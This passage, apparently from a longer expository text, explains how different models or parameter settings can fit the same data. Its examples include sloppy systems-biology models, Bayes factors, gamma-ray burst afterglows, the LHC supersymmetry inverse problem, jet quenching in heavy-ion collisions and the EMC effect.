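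Collecting more data of the same kind would often leave many parameters poorly constrained. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated the effect of fitting each model to 100 times as many data points as it had parameters, with a 10% error in each point. Most of the models would still have many parameters with uncertainties above 100%.

Yet such models can predict well. An earlier model of how rat cells respond to growth factors had 48 parameters, fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but the model still gave a narrow prediction for how active a protein called ERK would be after stimulation if one branch of the signalling pathway were blocked. As with the 1.05-kilogram melon, the prediction was narrow because the fit had fixed the combinations of parameters it depended on. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions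 about interventions.

Measuring the parameters one by one would be a much less efficient way to make the same prediction. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that all 24 relevant parameters would have to be measured to within 25%, and even one such measurement in a living cell would be difficult. If 23 were measured that precisely and the last could lie anywhere within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would probably be useless. This was true for about 18 of the 24 possible choices of the last parameter.

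### Objections to sloppiness

One objection is that sloppiness depends on the choice of parameters. In the melon example, the ratio between the eigenvalues is about 1,800 with *p* and *q*. If we instead use the price of a 1.05-kilogram melon, *c*, and the extra charge for another 50 grams, *d*, the bills become *c* − *d* and *c* + *d*, both eigenvalues equal 2, and the model is no longer sloppy. Gutenkunst and colleagues reply that rate constants and binding strengths are not arbitrary coordinates, because experimenters and evolution act on them directly. Similarly, the shopkeeper sets *p* and *q*, not *c* and *d*. The reply is convincing if the goal is to know the mechanism, but it also means that sloppiness is a property of the model and the chosen parameters together.

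A sloppy model can still be identifiable. Sloppiness depends on the ratio of the eigenvalues, while the uncertainty in a parameter also depends on the noise. If the customer knew each bill to a hundredth of a cent, the ratio would still be 1,800, but the customer would know both prices to within about a seventh of a cent. Gutenkunst and colleagues accept that the data also matter, and that experiments designed to measure each parameter separately would not produce a sloppy spectrum. The review *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology* describes a broad discussion about whether their work points to fundamental limits on modelling living systems. Jagadeesan, Raman and Tangirala (2023), in *Sloppiness*, still considered critical questions about the property unanswered.

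A sloppy model can fit and predict well even though it is wrong, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in mechanisms. Gutenkunst and colleagues give the example of a model with one pathway, whose parameters have been adjusted to stand in for two parallel pathways in the real cell. The model would predict correctly while both pathways were working, but could fail if an experiment blocked one of them.

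White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, found that trying to estimate the parameters precisely can expose such errors. The usual remedy for poorly known parameters is to add complementary experiments. But different experiments depend on different details of the system, and a new one may depend on a detail that the modeller left out. The model then fits the data poorly, which frustrates the attempt to get precise parameters but provides useful evidence about the mechanism.

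### What priors and Bayes factors can add

In Bayesian statistics, a researcher starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters set before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior. A prior can supply information that the data lack. *Thermodynamically consistent Bayesian analysis of closed biochemical reaction systems* gives an example. When reversible reactions form a closed loop, thermodynamics requires the product of the rate constants in one direction to equal the product in the other. In a loop of three reactions, five of the six constants therefore determine the sixth. Building such conditions into the prior makes a model less sloppy, and physics tested elsewhere justifies the conditions.

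Bayesians compare whole models with the Bayes factor. For each model, they average the likelihood over the prior, which gives the probability the model assigned to the data before any fitting. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two models' averages. It penalises flexibility because a model that could have fitted almost any data spreads its probability thinly over many possible results.

A Bayes factor cannot separate models that make the same predictions, though it may appear to. The $10 bill for five oranges weighing one kilogram fits both the piece-count account and the weight account. If every price per orange from $0 to $4 is equally likely beforehand, then every bill from $0 to $20 is equally likely under the piece-count account. The same is true under the weight account if every price per kilogram from $0 to $20 is equally likely, so the Bayes factor is 1. If the price per kilogram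 can instead range from $0 to $40, a $10 bill is half as likely under the weight account as under the piece-count account, and the Bayes factor favours the piece-count account by 2 to 1. This ratio comes entirely from the choice of range, and a thousand more bills for the same kind of oranges would not change it.

The list of candidate models also limits what inference can show. In *Information vs. Uncertainty as the Foundation for a Science of Environmental Modeling*, Nearing and Gupta (2017) point out that Bayesian inference is certain to converge on a true model only if the prior gives a true model some probability. They consider that unrealistic for complex systems, where every model is an approximation. The calculation will still rank the candidates even if all of them are wrong.

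### How a narrow prior hid a degeneracy

Researchers rarely calculate a posterior exactly. They usually estimate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the parameter space in random steps and, if it runs long enough, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In *Unraveling Parameter Degeneracy in GRB Data Analysis*, Garcia-Cifuentes, Becerra and colleagues (2023) tested whether this method would reveal a degeneracy they had introduced themselves.

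Their example was the afterglow of a gamma-ray burst. A collapsing star or a merger of two neutron stars can send out a jet at almost the speed of light, and the jet glows for days or months as it runs into the surrounding gas. At a given moment, a simple model of the brightness *F* at frequency ν is

*F* = *k* εₑ^(*p*−1) ν^((1−*p*)/2)

Here *p* describes the energies of the electrons that emit the light, and εₑ is the fraction of the energy that goes into those electrons. The factor *k* combines the energy of the explosion, the density of the gas and the strength of the magnetic field. The slope of a spectrum gives *p*, and its overall height gives the product *k* εₑ^(*p*−1), so the spectrum cannot determine *k* and εₑ separately.

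Garcia-Cifuentes and colleagues generated artificial data from this model with 10% noise. They let εₑ range from 0.00001 to 0.3 but restricted *k* to between 3.5 × 10⁹ and 6.5 × 10⁹. The calculation passed the standard convergence check after 10,600 steps and gave εₑ = 0.0011 ± 0.0002, with a clear peak. By their analysis, every value between 0.00074 and 0.00126 should have been equally probable. Most of the apparent precision came from the limits on *k*, since a flat distribution over that range of εₑ would already have a mean of 0.0010 and a standard deviation of 0.00015.

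The problem remained for a real burst, even with wider priors. GRB 170817A came from a merger of two neutron stars that also produced gravitational waves, and astronomers followed its afterglow for 940 days. Six numbers describe the observations well: the slope of the spectrum, the height, time and sharpness of the peak, and how steeply the light rises and falls. The energy, the gas density, εₑ and the corresponding magnetic fraction affect the curve only through the height and time of the peak, so there are two constraints on four unknowns. Multiplying the energy and the density by almost three and dividing the magnetic fraction by ten gives the same curve.

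The posterior nevertheless had clear peaks for the energy and the density, and anyone who looked only at those plots would have concluded that the data determined both. This time there was one warning sign, because the calculation had not converged after 100,000 steps. When Garcia-Cifuentes and colleagues instead used the known scaling and an independent upper limit on the gas density, the possible energies spanned a factor of more than 100, and the magnetic fraction could be anything from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.3.

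All the light in this burst, from radio to X-rays, belonged to one segment of the spectrum. If observations of a burst covered several segments, the positions of the breaks between them would provide some of the missing constraints. Images of the jet and measurements of the light's polarisation could also help.

### Simulated totals and simulated distributions

Tests on artificial data are useful because the researcher knows the right answer. They can also show which additional observable would break a degeneracy before anyone builds an instrument to measure it.

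In *Calibrating cosmological simulations with implicit likelihood inference using galaxy growth observables*, Jo, Genel and colleagues (2022) did this for the growth of galaxies. They trained neural networks on about 1,000 simulations of the universe to predict a simulation's results from six parameters. Two of the parameters describe the universe as a whole, and the other four set the strength of the winds from stars and black holes that push gas around. Their aggregate observable was the total rate of star formation in a given volume of space over cosmic time.

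Jo and colleagues inferred parameter settings that reproduced a known star-formation history with an error of only 0.17%. But quite different settings did so as well, and new runs of the full simulation confirmed the degeneracy. The team then used the number of galaxies at each stellar mass, at several epochs. Splitting the galaxies by mass broke the degeneracy that the total had left.

### The LHC inverse problem

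Particle physicists carried out an ambitious test of this kind shortly before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva started up. The test concerned supersymmetry, a hypothetical extension of the standard model, the established theory of particle physics. Under supersymmetry, every known particle has a partner. In *Supersymmetry and the LHC Inverse Problem*, Arkani-Hamed, Kane and colleagues asked whether physicists who discovered such partners could work back from the collider's data to the underlying theory.

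The simplest version of supersymmetry has about 105 free parameters. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues varied the 15 that matter most for the LHC, nearly all of them masses, and picked 43,026 settings at random. For each setting, which they called a model, they simulated 10 inverse femtobarns of data, the amount they expected from about a year of collisions.

They described each simulated data set with 1,808 observables. Some were counts of events with particular combinations of particles, nearly all of them expressed as ratios. The others described the shapes of distributions, such as that of the combined mass of two electrons. They divided each distribution into parts with equal numbers of events, typically tenths, and recorded where the boundaries lay. To compare models A and B, they calculated

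(Δ*S*)² = (1/*n*) Σ [(*s*ᵢᴬ − *s*ᵢᴮ)/σᵢ]²

where *s*ᵢ is the value of observable *i*, σᵢ is its error, and *n* is the number of observables with enough events to be informative. They then simulated some models a second time with different random numbers. In 95% of these repeats, (Δ*S*)² between the two runs of the same model was below 0.285. They counted two different models as degenerate if their distance was below that figure too.

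By this criterion, 283 of more than 900 million possible pairs were degenerate. The number is small because the sample covered the parameter space extremely thinly, but it can still be used to estimate how many distinguishable outcomes there are, just as a few shared birthdays in a group can be used to estimate roughly how many days a year has. If *m* models fall at random into *N* distinguishable outcomes, about *m*²/2*N* pairs will share an outcome. With 43,026 models and 283 pairs, *N* is about 3.3 million. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues estimated that the parameter space held about 100 million meaningfully different models, so each outcome would fit about 30 of them on average.

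The 1,808 observables cannot determine the 15 parameters because the observables are strongly correlated. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues estimated from how the number of pairs grew with distance that the observables behaved like only five or six independent ones. Adding more of the same kind would therefore not help much.

The models that fitted a given outcome formed small islands far apart in parameter space. The data constrained the mass of the gluino, the partner of the particle that carries the strong force, to about 10%. Most of the ambiguity was in the partners of the Higgs boson and of the particles that carry the electromagnetic and weak forces. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues found three main patterns:

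- In "flippers", the masses stay almost the same but two of the particles swap identities.
- In "sliders", a whole set of masses moves up or down together. The lightest partner escapes the detector unseen, so most observables depend only on differences between masses.
- In "squeezers", two masses are so close that the decay from one particle to the other leaves too little energy to detect, which hides one of them.

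In these pairs, other masses also shifted and compensated for the remaining differences, much as tuning would. The degeneracies almost disappeared when the models regularly produced partners of the electron and related particles, whose decays leave more informative traces.

An average over so many observables might hide one large difference that distinguishes a pair. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues checked this for events with two electrons or muons, which are relatively easy to tell from ordinary collisions. Of the 283 pairs, 16% had at least one such observable that differed by more than five standard errors. But so did 23% of the repeated runs of identical models, so the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

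Their treatment of one featured pair of models is less secure. The two models differed by seven to eight standard errors in the balance of positive and negative charges among events with a single electron or muon. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues discounted this difference because ordinary collisions would obscure it and small changes in other masses might reduce it. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers simulated neither the ordinary collisions nor a model with the changed masses.

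The number 283 also depends on the set-up. *General Features of Supersymmetric Signals at the ILC* (2007) argues that including ordinary collisions and systematic errors would make more models indistinguishable. But most studies at the time assumed that the LHC would eventually collect 30 times as much data, and physicists could have used other observables.

### Adding dark matter

Altunkaynak, Holmes and Nelson (2008), in *Solving the LHC Inverse Problem with Dark Matter Observations*, looked for the missing information outside the collider. In many supersymmetric models, the lightest partner is stable and could make up dark matter. The flippers show that its identity is hard to determine at the LHC, but that identity strongly affects how often the particle bounces off atomic nuclei and how many gamma rays are produced when two such particles annihilate.

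They removed a few models in which the lightest partner had an electric charge, which left 276 pairs. They then calculated what gamma-ray telescopes and existing and planned xenon or germanium detectors would record. Their strict criterion for the detectors required both models in a pair to produce at least 100 events and the two counts to differ by at least five standard errors. The dark-matter observations separated 101 of the 276 pairs with conservative assumptions throughout, and 186 with slightly more optimistic assumptions about background events.

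For comparison, Altunkaynak and colleagues report that a proposed 500 GeV electron–positron collider would separate only 57 pairs at the same level of significance. In many of the other models, the new particles were too heavy for it to produce. The dark-matter experiments separated more pairs because they were sensitive to a property that barely affected the LHC observables.

Both dark-matter figures assume we know exactly how much dark matter there is near the Earth and how it interacts with nuclei, which Altunkaynak and colleagues say are often the largest uncertainties. All but one of the models also predicted the wrong amount of dark matter left over from the early universe, so no pair had two models that matched the observed amount. The team argues that many pairs could be adjusted to match it, and that other processes could have made up a shortfall. When they excluded models with too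 much dark matter and applied three other indirect constraints, 77 pairs remained. The exercise is still hypothetical, because the LHC has not found any supersymmetric particles.

### Thousands of gene networks

Researchers ran a similar search among rival mechanisms with real data from the nematode worm *Pristonchus pacificus*. Each worm develops one of two mouth shapes, and the genes *eud-1*, *sult-1* and *nhr-40* help determine which. The researchers wrote down 13,824 possible networks in which the proteins made by these genes switch one another's genes on or off. They had measurements of the genes' activity during development, but none of the proteins.

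Before using the real data, the researchers generated artificial data from one of the networks. With frequent measurements and little noise, the true network fitted best. With about as many measurements and as much noise as in the real experiment, it still fitted reasonably well, but the fit did not recover the correct parameter values. A rival that shared several of its connections fitted about as well, while two networks with entirely different connections fitted much worse. Data of this quality could therefore rule out some kinds of network but could not identify the true one.

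The real data gave a similar result. About 1,000 of the 13,824 networks fitted the measurements from normal worms acceptably. Only about 35% of those networks had the full set of features that defined a common group, which included the protein NHR-40 controlling both *eud-1* and its own gene.

Interventions left far fewer candidate networks. In worms without a working *eud-1* gene, only a handful of the possible networks fitted well, and the best two differed in whether SULT-1 switches on *nhr-40*. In worms without *sult-1*, about ten fitted. The researchers found one network that was acceptable in all three experiments, which they present as a possible explanation, not a proven one. Disabling *nhr-40* would be an obvious next test, since that gene is central to the networks that fit. More frequent measurements, or direct measurements of the proteins, could also distinguish between the remaining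 networks.

### Rivals that nobody simulated

Simulated tests are better at proving that a degeneracy exists than at proving that there is none. Two worked-out models that produce the same data are enough to show that the data cannot distinguish between them. But if only one of the tested models fits, the test has ruled out only the other models it included.

The worm study examined every combination within its chosen family, but the real network involves more than three genes. If NHR-40 acts on *eud-1* through a gene outside the model, the connection between them in the fitted network is only indirect. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues likewise compared supersymmetric models only with each other. They noted that other theories, including those with extra dimensions, can produce similar missing-energy signals, and said they knew of no systematic way to tell all these theories apart.

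Artificial data also come from the same kind of model that the researcher then fits, so at least one setting is certain to be right, which is not guaranteed with real data. When Jo and colleagues fitted their simulations to observations of real galaxies, they could match the total star-formation history very well, but significant discrepancies remained when they fitted the numbers of galaxies at each mass. Either the simulations leave out something about how galaxies form or the observations are inconsistent, and neither problem had been visible in the fit to the total.

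## Rival models fitted to one measured ratio in jet suppression and the EMC effect

Nuclear physicists have met this kind of degeneracy in real data, where nobody knew the right answer in advance. In two well-documented cases, they measured a ratio comparing a large nucleus with a simpler system, and several incompatible models could reproduce that ratio.

### Fast particles that go missing

When two gold or lead nuclei collide at nearly the speed of light, they briefly form a quark–gluon plasma, matter so hot that quarks and gluons move freely instead of staying inside protons and neutrons. At the start of the collision, a few quarks and gluons (together called partons) hit each other hard and fly off sideways. Each one loses energy as it crosses the plasma, then turns into a jet, a narrow spray of particles called hadrons, such as pions. Detectors record only these hadrons.

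Physicists describe the loss with the nuclear modification factor:

R_AA = N_AA / (N_coll × N_pp)

N_AA is the number of hadrons with a given momentum at right angles to the beam in a collision of two nuclei, and N_pp is the same count for a collision of two protons. N_coll is the expected number of collisions between individual protons and neutrons when the nuclei meet. If a nuclear collision were only a set of these smaller collisions, each independent of the others, R_AA would be about 1.

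*The theory and phenomenology of perturbative QCD based jet quenching* (Majumder and van Leeuwen, 2010) reviews measurements from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). In the most head-on gold collisions, R_AA for pions is about 0.2 and hardly changes with momentum above 4 GeV. For photons, which pass through the plasma almost undisturbed, the ratio is close to 1. Hard collisions therefore happen at about the expected rate, so the suppression must come later. Collisions of deuterons with gold, which provide nuclear matter but little or no plasma, show no clear sign of energy loss.

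These controls show that the plasma removes fast hadrons, but not how it does so.

### Two accounts of the same 0.2

Suppose the number of partons at momentum *p* falls as *p*⁻⁷, and treat the partons as if detectors could see them directly. If every parton keeps a fraction *f* of its momentum, the partons that end at *p* started at *p*/*f*, where they were rarer by a factor of *f*⁷. The loss also squeezes them into a narrower range of momentum, which raises their number per GeV by 1/*f*. The ratio is therefore

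R_AA = *f*⁷/*f* = *f*⁶

If every parton loses the same fraction of its momentum, an R_AA of 0.2 requires *f* = 0.765, a loss of about 24%. The ratio would also be 0.2 if the plasma absorbed 80% of the partons and the other 20% escaped untouched. Suitable mixtures of the two also give 0.2, for example if the plasma absorbs 40% of the partons and the rest lose 17% of their momentum.

Collisions that produce a quark and a photon could distinguish these accounts. The two fly off in opposite directions with nearly equal momentum, and the photon escapes the plasma, so its momentum shows roughly how much the quark had at the start. Suppose the photon has 15 GeV. If every parton loses 24%, the quark always comes out with about 11.5 GeV. If the plasma instead absorbs 80% of partons and leaves the rest unchanged, one quark in five comes out with the full 15 GeV.

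Real detectors measure hadrons, each of which carries only part of the quark's momentum, so the contrast is less sharp. Renk (2006), in *Towards jet tomography*, tested whether it would persist.

### Renk's test

Renk tuned one or two parameters in each of five schematic models of energy loss and compared the resulting R_AA with RHIC data. He also included a more realistic simulation in which the plasma expands like a fluid.

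In the first model, an opaque core absorbs every parton that enters it and a transparent halo lets the rest through. The second model blurs the boundary between the core and the halo. In the third, every parton loses the same number of GeV. In the fourth, losses of all sizes up to some maximum are equally likely, as they might be in a large but partly transparent plasma. In the fifth, every parton loses the same fraction of its momentum.

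All but the fifth agreed well with the data above 5 GeV. With a fixed fractional loss of 30%, R_AA kept falling as momentum rose, whereas the measured ratio is nearly flat. The simple *p*⁻⁷ spectrum hides this mismatch because it gives the same ratio at every momentum. If the spectrum steepens at high momentum, the ratio falls. Where the number of partons falls as *p*⁻⁹, the same 24% loss gives an R_AA of only 0.12.

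The data ruled out energy loss that depends strongly on the parton's initial energy, but did not determine the shape of the loss distribution. Renk concluded that R_AA carries almost no information about the plasma's structure.

He then simulated events with a 15 GeV photon, calculated the spectrum of hadrons on the opposite side, and divided it by the spectrum that quarks would produce if none of them lost energy. Pure absorption gives a flat ratio, since it reduces the number of quarks without changing their momentum. Energy loss makes the ratio fall as momentum rises. The different accounts gave clearly distinct curves.

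Renk also tried to recover the mechanism from each curve by fitting a formula in which a share *T* of the quarks escapes without losing energy, a share *L* loses an energy Δ*E*, and the plasma absorbs the rest.

| Account | Tuned to match R_AA | *T* | *L* | Δ*E* (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque core, transparent halo | 18% escape | 0.19 | about 0 | undefined |
| Blurred core and halo | 30% in the transparent part, typical loss of 17 GeV elsewhere | 0.20 | 0.25 | 4.28 |
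| Same loss for every parton | 5 GeV lost | 0 | 1.53 | 5.24 |
| All losses up to a maximum | maximum of 14 GeV | 0.16 | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Fluid simulation | – | 0.12 | 0.07 | 4.38 |

This second step worked less well. The fit returned similar numbers for the blurred core and for the account with all losses up to a maximum, although their mechanisms differ. It also gave an impossible share of 1.53, which Renk attributed to the limited range of hadron momentum in the fit. The fitted loss was always near 4 GeV, probably because a 15 GeV quark that loses much more leaves few hadrons above the 4 GeV cut. Varying the momentum of the photon and the hadrons would probe more of the distribution. Photon events could separate the accounts in a simulation, but inferring a mechanism from the data would still require a model.

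### One constant and many values

Most models of jet suppression have a parameter for how strongly the plasma acts on a parton, called the transport coefficient q̂ ("q-hat"). It is the average squared sideways momentum that a parton picks up per unit of distance, usually given in GeV² per femtometre (fm). A femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a proton.

In the leading explanation, light quarks and gluons lose energy by radiating gluons when they collide with the plasma. Fries (2010), in *High Energy Nuclear Collisions*, explains why this loss is proportional to q̂*L*², where *L* is the path length. A radiated gluon takes time to separate from the parton, and collisions during that time act together instead of each producing a gluon. In elastic collisions, where the parton bounces off plasma particles without radiating, the loss is proportional to *L*.

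If a measurement fixes only q̂*L*², the inferred q̂ depends on the assumed path length *L*. In *A comparative study of Jet-quenching Schemes*, a realistic calculation of the collision's geometry gave an average path of about 2 fm, a third of the length in simpler estimates, so its q̂ was nine times as large. The paper warns that when the only data are totals such as R_AA, adjusting undetectable properties of the plasma can hide differences between theories.

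By 2006, published values ranged from 0.35 to 10 GeV²/fm. The spread could have come from the theories themselves or from the different assumptions their users had made about the plasma. In *Systematic Comparison of Jet Energy-Loss Schemes in a Realistic Hydrodynamic Medium* (2008), Bass, Gale and colleagues tried to separate these causes by running three theories in the same simulated plasma, with the same starting partons and the same rules for turning partons into hadrons.

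The Higher Twist (HT) theory adapts calculations of how electrons scatter off nuclei. ASW adds up many independent emissions of low-energy gluons. AMY assumes an extremely hot plasma in equilibrium and calculates how often a parton radiates in it. Bass and colleagues reduced each theory to one free parameter and fitted it to a single measurement from the most head-on collisions. They then predicted how R_AA would vary with momentum and with how directly the nuclei collided.

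All three predictions described the data reasonably well, but their values of q̂ differed widely. The table gives q̂ (in GeV²/fm) at the hottest point of the plasma, just after it formed.

| How q̂ varies within the plasma | HT | AMY | ASW |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cube of the temperature | 2.3 | 4.1 | 10 |
| With the energy density to the power ¾ | 4.5 | – | 18.5 |
| With the entropy density | 4.3 | – | – |

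With the same temperature rule, the q̂ values differ by a factor of more than four. Changing the rule roughly doubles q̂ in both HT and ASW, and nobody knew which rule was right. The theories' predictions also agreed on where in the plasma the surviving partons had started, so more detail about the suppression would not necessarily distinguish the theories.

Bass and colleagues concluded that the spread had to come from the theories' own approximations, not from the plasma or the starting conditions. But Majumder and van Leeuwen point out that the theories treated the same simulated plasma differently. AMY allowed no energy loss in the first 0.6 fm/*c* (the time light takes to travel 0.6 fm) or after the plasma had turned into hadrons. ASW left out energy loss in the early period but included it in the late one, and HT included it in both. The treatment of the early period alone can change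 q̂ by a factor of two, so part of the spread may reflect assumptions about when a parton loses energy.

Splitting the data by direction seemed a promising way to distinguish the models. When two nuclei collide off-centre, the plasma is almond-shaped, and partons that leave along the short axis cross less of it. ASW predicted a larger difference in suppression between the directions than HT or AMY did. But the available measurement came from an earlier set of collisions in which R_AA, averaged over all directions, was 0.41, compared with 0.35 in the set that Bass and colleagues had used for tuning. The two values agreed within their errors, but switching between them changed q̂ by 20 to 40%, which was too much for a useful comparison. A later measurement came closest to ASW, but its statistical errors were still sizable.

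### The recoil ratio

A hard collision usually produces pairs of partons that fly in opposite directions. Experimenters can select events with one fast hadron, the trigger, and count the hadrons on the opposite side. The recoil ratio I_AA is this count per trigger in nuclear collisions, divided by the same count in proton collisions. Fries calls I_AA the first true challenge for models of jet suppression and notes that some studies needed a value of q̂ to fit I_AA that was incompatible with the value they needed to fit R_AA.

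The trigger for I_AA is a very fast hadron. The parton that produced it has probably lost little energy, so it tends to start near the surface and travel outwards. Its partner then has to cross more plasma than the average parton. Suppose someone tunes a radiative model and an elastic model to give the same loss over an average path. Over a path twice as long, the loss doubles in the elastic model but quadruples in the radiative one. Averaging over all partons hides this difference, but I_AA can reveal it because the partners tend to take longer paths.

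In gold collisions at RHIC with a trigger hadron of 8 to 15 GeV, the recoil yield fell to about a quarter of its value in deuteron–gold collisions. Majumder and van Leeuwen describe a comparison with four models, each tuned to match R_AA. Three schematic elastic models gave too little recoil suppression, while a radiative model based on ASW fitted both ratios with the same parameter. Majumder and van Leeuwen took this as evidence that radiation dominates for light quarks and gluons. The plasma's expansion complicates the argument, because a parton that starts near the surface and travels inwards may reach the centre only after the plasma there has cooled.

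Charm and bottom quarks are heavier and slower than light quarks of the same momentum, so they should radiate less. Experimenters track them through the electrons from their decays. With the strength that fits the light hadrons, the radiative model predicted less suppression of these electrons than the experiment found. Matching the data requires multiplying the best theoretical estimate of q̂ by 2 to 5 for light hadrons, but by more than 25 for the electrons. The measurement's large, correlated errors left the conflict inconclusive. Adding elastic collisions for heavy quarks reduced the conflict but didn't remove it.

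I_AA ruled out three models that R_AA had allowed. The model that passed was not necessarily complete, because it fitted two observables but did not fit a third well.

### The JETSCAPE calibration

Later studies fitted many measurements at once. The largest of these comes from the JETSCAPE collaboration, which develops software that simulates a whole collision in stages. In *Bayesian Inference analysis of jet quenching* (2024), Ehlers, Chen and colleagues fitted six parameters to 729 measurements of R_AA from RHIC and the LHC, compared with 66 in their earlier calibration. The new data included R_AA for whole jets, which experimenters reconstruct by adding up the particles within a chosen radius around the jet's direction.

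The calculation took about 5.5 million processor-core hours, but the data hardly constrained two of the six parameters, and the posterior for a third favoured large values without peaking within the prior's range. Two others partly compensated for each other: the strength of the interaction and the point at which the simulation switches to a stage where partons radiate more. An earlier switch needed a weaker interaction to fit the data.

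If q̂, adjusted for temperature, is a property of the plasma, every kind of measurement should give the same value. Ehlers and colleagues therefore fitted the hadron data and the jet data separately. Both posteriors had a single clear peak, but the fit to the hadron data gave a higher q̂. For a quark of 100 GeV at one reference temperature, the two distributions overlapped by only 35.3%.

Ehlers and colleagues split the data again to test whether the discrepancy came from the difference between hadrons and jets, the temperature of the plasma or the energy of the partons. The disagreement between hadrons and jets looked much the same in head-on and off-centre collisions, which produce plasmas with different temperatures. But when the fit used only hadrons above 30 GeV, which come from partons with energies similar to those that made the jets, the result moved close to the one from jets. The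 most likely fault is therefore the model's rule for how energy loss depends on parton energy.

A single fit to all 729 measurements would have hidden this. The combined posterior lay between the other two, closer to the one from hadrons, because the slow hadrons have the smallest experimental errors. Ehlers (2025), in *Bayesian inference and jet quenching*, points out that the theory is expected to be least reliable for these particles. They still had the most influence on the result because the calculation included no uncertainty for the theory.

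The two JETSCAPE calibrations also show rival mechanisms giving similar results. A parton's virtuality measures how far it is from being a free particle, and it starts high and falls as the parton radiates. In the first stage of the jet, q̂ increased with virtuality in the earlier calibration. In the newer one it decreases, because a highly virtual parton and its radiation are too close together for the plasma to resolve them. At the same virtuality, the two calibrations gave values of q̂ that agreed within their errors, and both fitted the hadron data about equally well by eye. Ehlers and colleagues report that a more detailed comparison favours the decreasing form, but they had not yet used formal statistical tools to choose between the models.

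### Flexible models and tests without refitting

A more flexible model can reduce the influence of an arbitrary formula. Ehlers describes a calibration in which q̂ could vary with temperature in almost any smooth way, fitted to data on single hadrons, hadron pairs and photon–hadron pairs. The results agreed with JETSCAPE's earlier calibration over most of the temperature range, but q̂ rose steeply near the temperature at which the plasma turns into hadrons. The model allowed no energy loss below that temperature, so the fit compensated with extra loss just above it. The flexible formula exposed this compensation, although its parameters have no clear physical meaning.

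In *Bayesian inference constraints on jet quenching*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test of agreement. They fitted a six-parameter JETSCAPE model to subsets of LHC data, divided by how close to head-on the nuclei collided, by collision energy, and by whether hadrons or jets were measured. They then used the parameters from one subset to predict another, without refitting.

The fits to head-on and off-centre collisions were largely compatible. The other divisions of the data produced moderate shifts, but the ranges of q̂ still overlapped. The quality of the predictions varied between subsets. Overlap in q̂ is a weak test because broad posteriors overlap easily, and models with the same q̂ at a reference temperature and energy can differ at other temperatures and energies. Kim and colleagues therefore treat overlap as necessary but not sufficient for a universal description.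 Their error estimates do not include uncertainty about the simulated plasma or about how partons become hadrons, so a failed prediction does not show that the theory of energy loss is wrong.

One proposal is to measure jets that contain a fast leading hadron, which would connect the hadron and jet samples. Fast hadrons come mostly from jets that lost little energy, whereas R_AA for jets includes a wider variety of jets.

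### When R_AA does constrain models

Renk's conclusion that R_AA contains almost no information applies to a nearly flat curve for one kind of particle. The ratio can be more informative when experimenters break it down, for example by momentum. Even in Renk's test, the dependence on momentum ruled out a fixed fractional loss. In the JETSCAPE study, a cut on hadron momentum showed where the model was probably wrong.

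If a parton radiates a gluon at a wide angle, a narrow jet loses that energy, but a wider jet may still include it. Comparing R_AA at several jet radii therefore gives information about where the lost energy goes that a count of single hadrons does not. Ehlers gives the example of LIDO, another simulation, which researchers calibrated on hadrons, jets and particles containing charm quarks. The calibrated model described many measurements that the fit had not used, but it had difficulty with how R_AA changes with jet radius, a problem that the calibration had not revealed.

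### A dip in the quark distribution

The second case began with an unexpected result in 1983. The European Muon Collaboration (EMC) at CERN fired muons, heavier relatives of electrons, at iron and deuterium. At high energy, a muon scatters from a single quark. The muon's change in energy and direction gives *x*, roughly the fraction of the momentum of a nucleon (a proton or neutron) that the quark carried. The collaboration compared the scattering rate per nucleon in iron with the rate in deuterium.

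The binding energy of a nucleus is less than 1% of its mass, so most physicists expected a ratio close to 1, except at high *x*, where the motion of the nucleons increases it. Instead, the ratio fell as *x* rose. Later experiments confirmed the fall, but not the large excess that the collaboration had reported at low *x*. The EMC effect is the steady drop in the ratio between *x* = 0.3 and *x* = 0.7, which reaches some 10 to 15% below 1 in heavy nuclei.

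The ratio combines scattering from every nucleon in the nucleus, so a small change in all of them can produce the same ratio as a large change in a few. The nucleons may also be unchanged inside, if the nucleus only alters their energy and motion.

### Binding without changed nucleons

Removing a nucleon from a nucleus takes energy. Suppose it takes 40 MeV on average, about 4% of a nucleon's mass. The bound nucleon then behaves as if it had 4% less energy, so a quark at a measured *x* of 0.6 actually carries 0.6/0.96 = 0.625 of its nucleon's momentum. Quarks with a large share of the momentum are rare. If their number falls as (1 − *x*)³, the ratio is

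(1 − 0.625)³/(1 − 0.6)³ = 0.82

The same calculation gives 0.95 at *x* = 0.3. This simple model roughly reproduces the size of the fall with unchanged nucleons, and the nucleons' motion raises the ratio again at higher *x*.

The difficulty is that something else has to carry the 4% of the nucleus's momentum that the nucleons don't. The natural candidates are pions, which nucleons exchange as part of the force between them. But extra pions would bring extra antiquarks, and a 1990 experiment at Fermilab found no significant excess of antiquarks in nuclei. Miller and Smith argued in *Return of the EMC Effect* (2002) that if nucleons are the only constituents and carry all the momentum, binding has almost no effect on the ratio.

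Supporters of a binding explanation can reply that simple models leave out the high-momentum nucleons in nuclei, and that a bound nucleon differs in energy from a free one with the same momentum. Kulagin and Petti (2006) combined binding, motion, pions and a correction for this energy difference, and reproduced the measured ratios well. But they had to fit the correction to nuclear data, and it amounts to a small change in the nucleon's structure. The fit shows that binding can explain much of the effect, but not that it is enough by itself.

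### Many slightly changed nucleons or a few that change a lot

Most of the time, a nucleon moves in the average field of the others, called the mean field. Occasionally two nucleons come very close together and fly apart with high, nearly opposite momenta. At any moment, about a fifth of the nucleons in a medium or heavy nucleus belong to such a short-range correlated pair.

Suppose the EMC ratio is 0.88 at some *x*. If only the paired 20% of nucleons change, their contribution at that *x* must fall by 60%, because 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If only the other 80% change, a fall of 15% is enough, because 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. Both changes produce the same ratio, so one ratio from one nucleus isn't enough to distinguish them.

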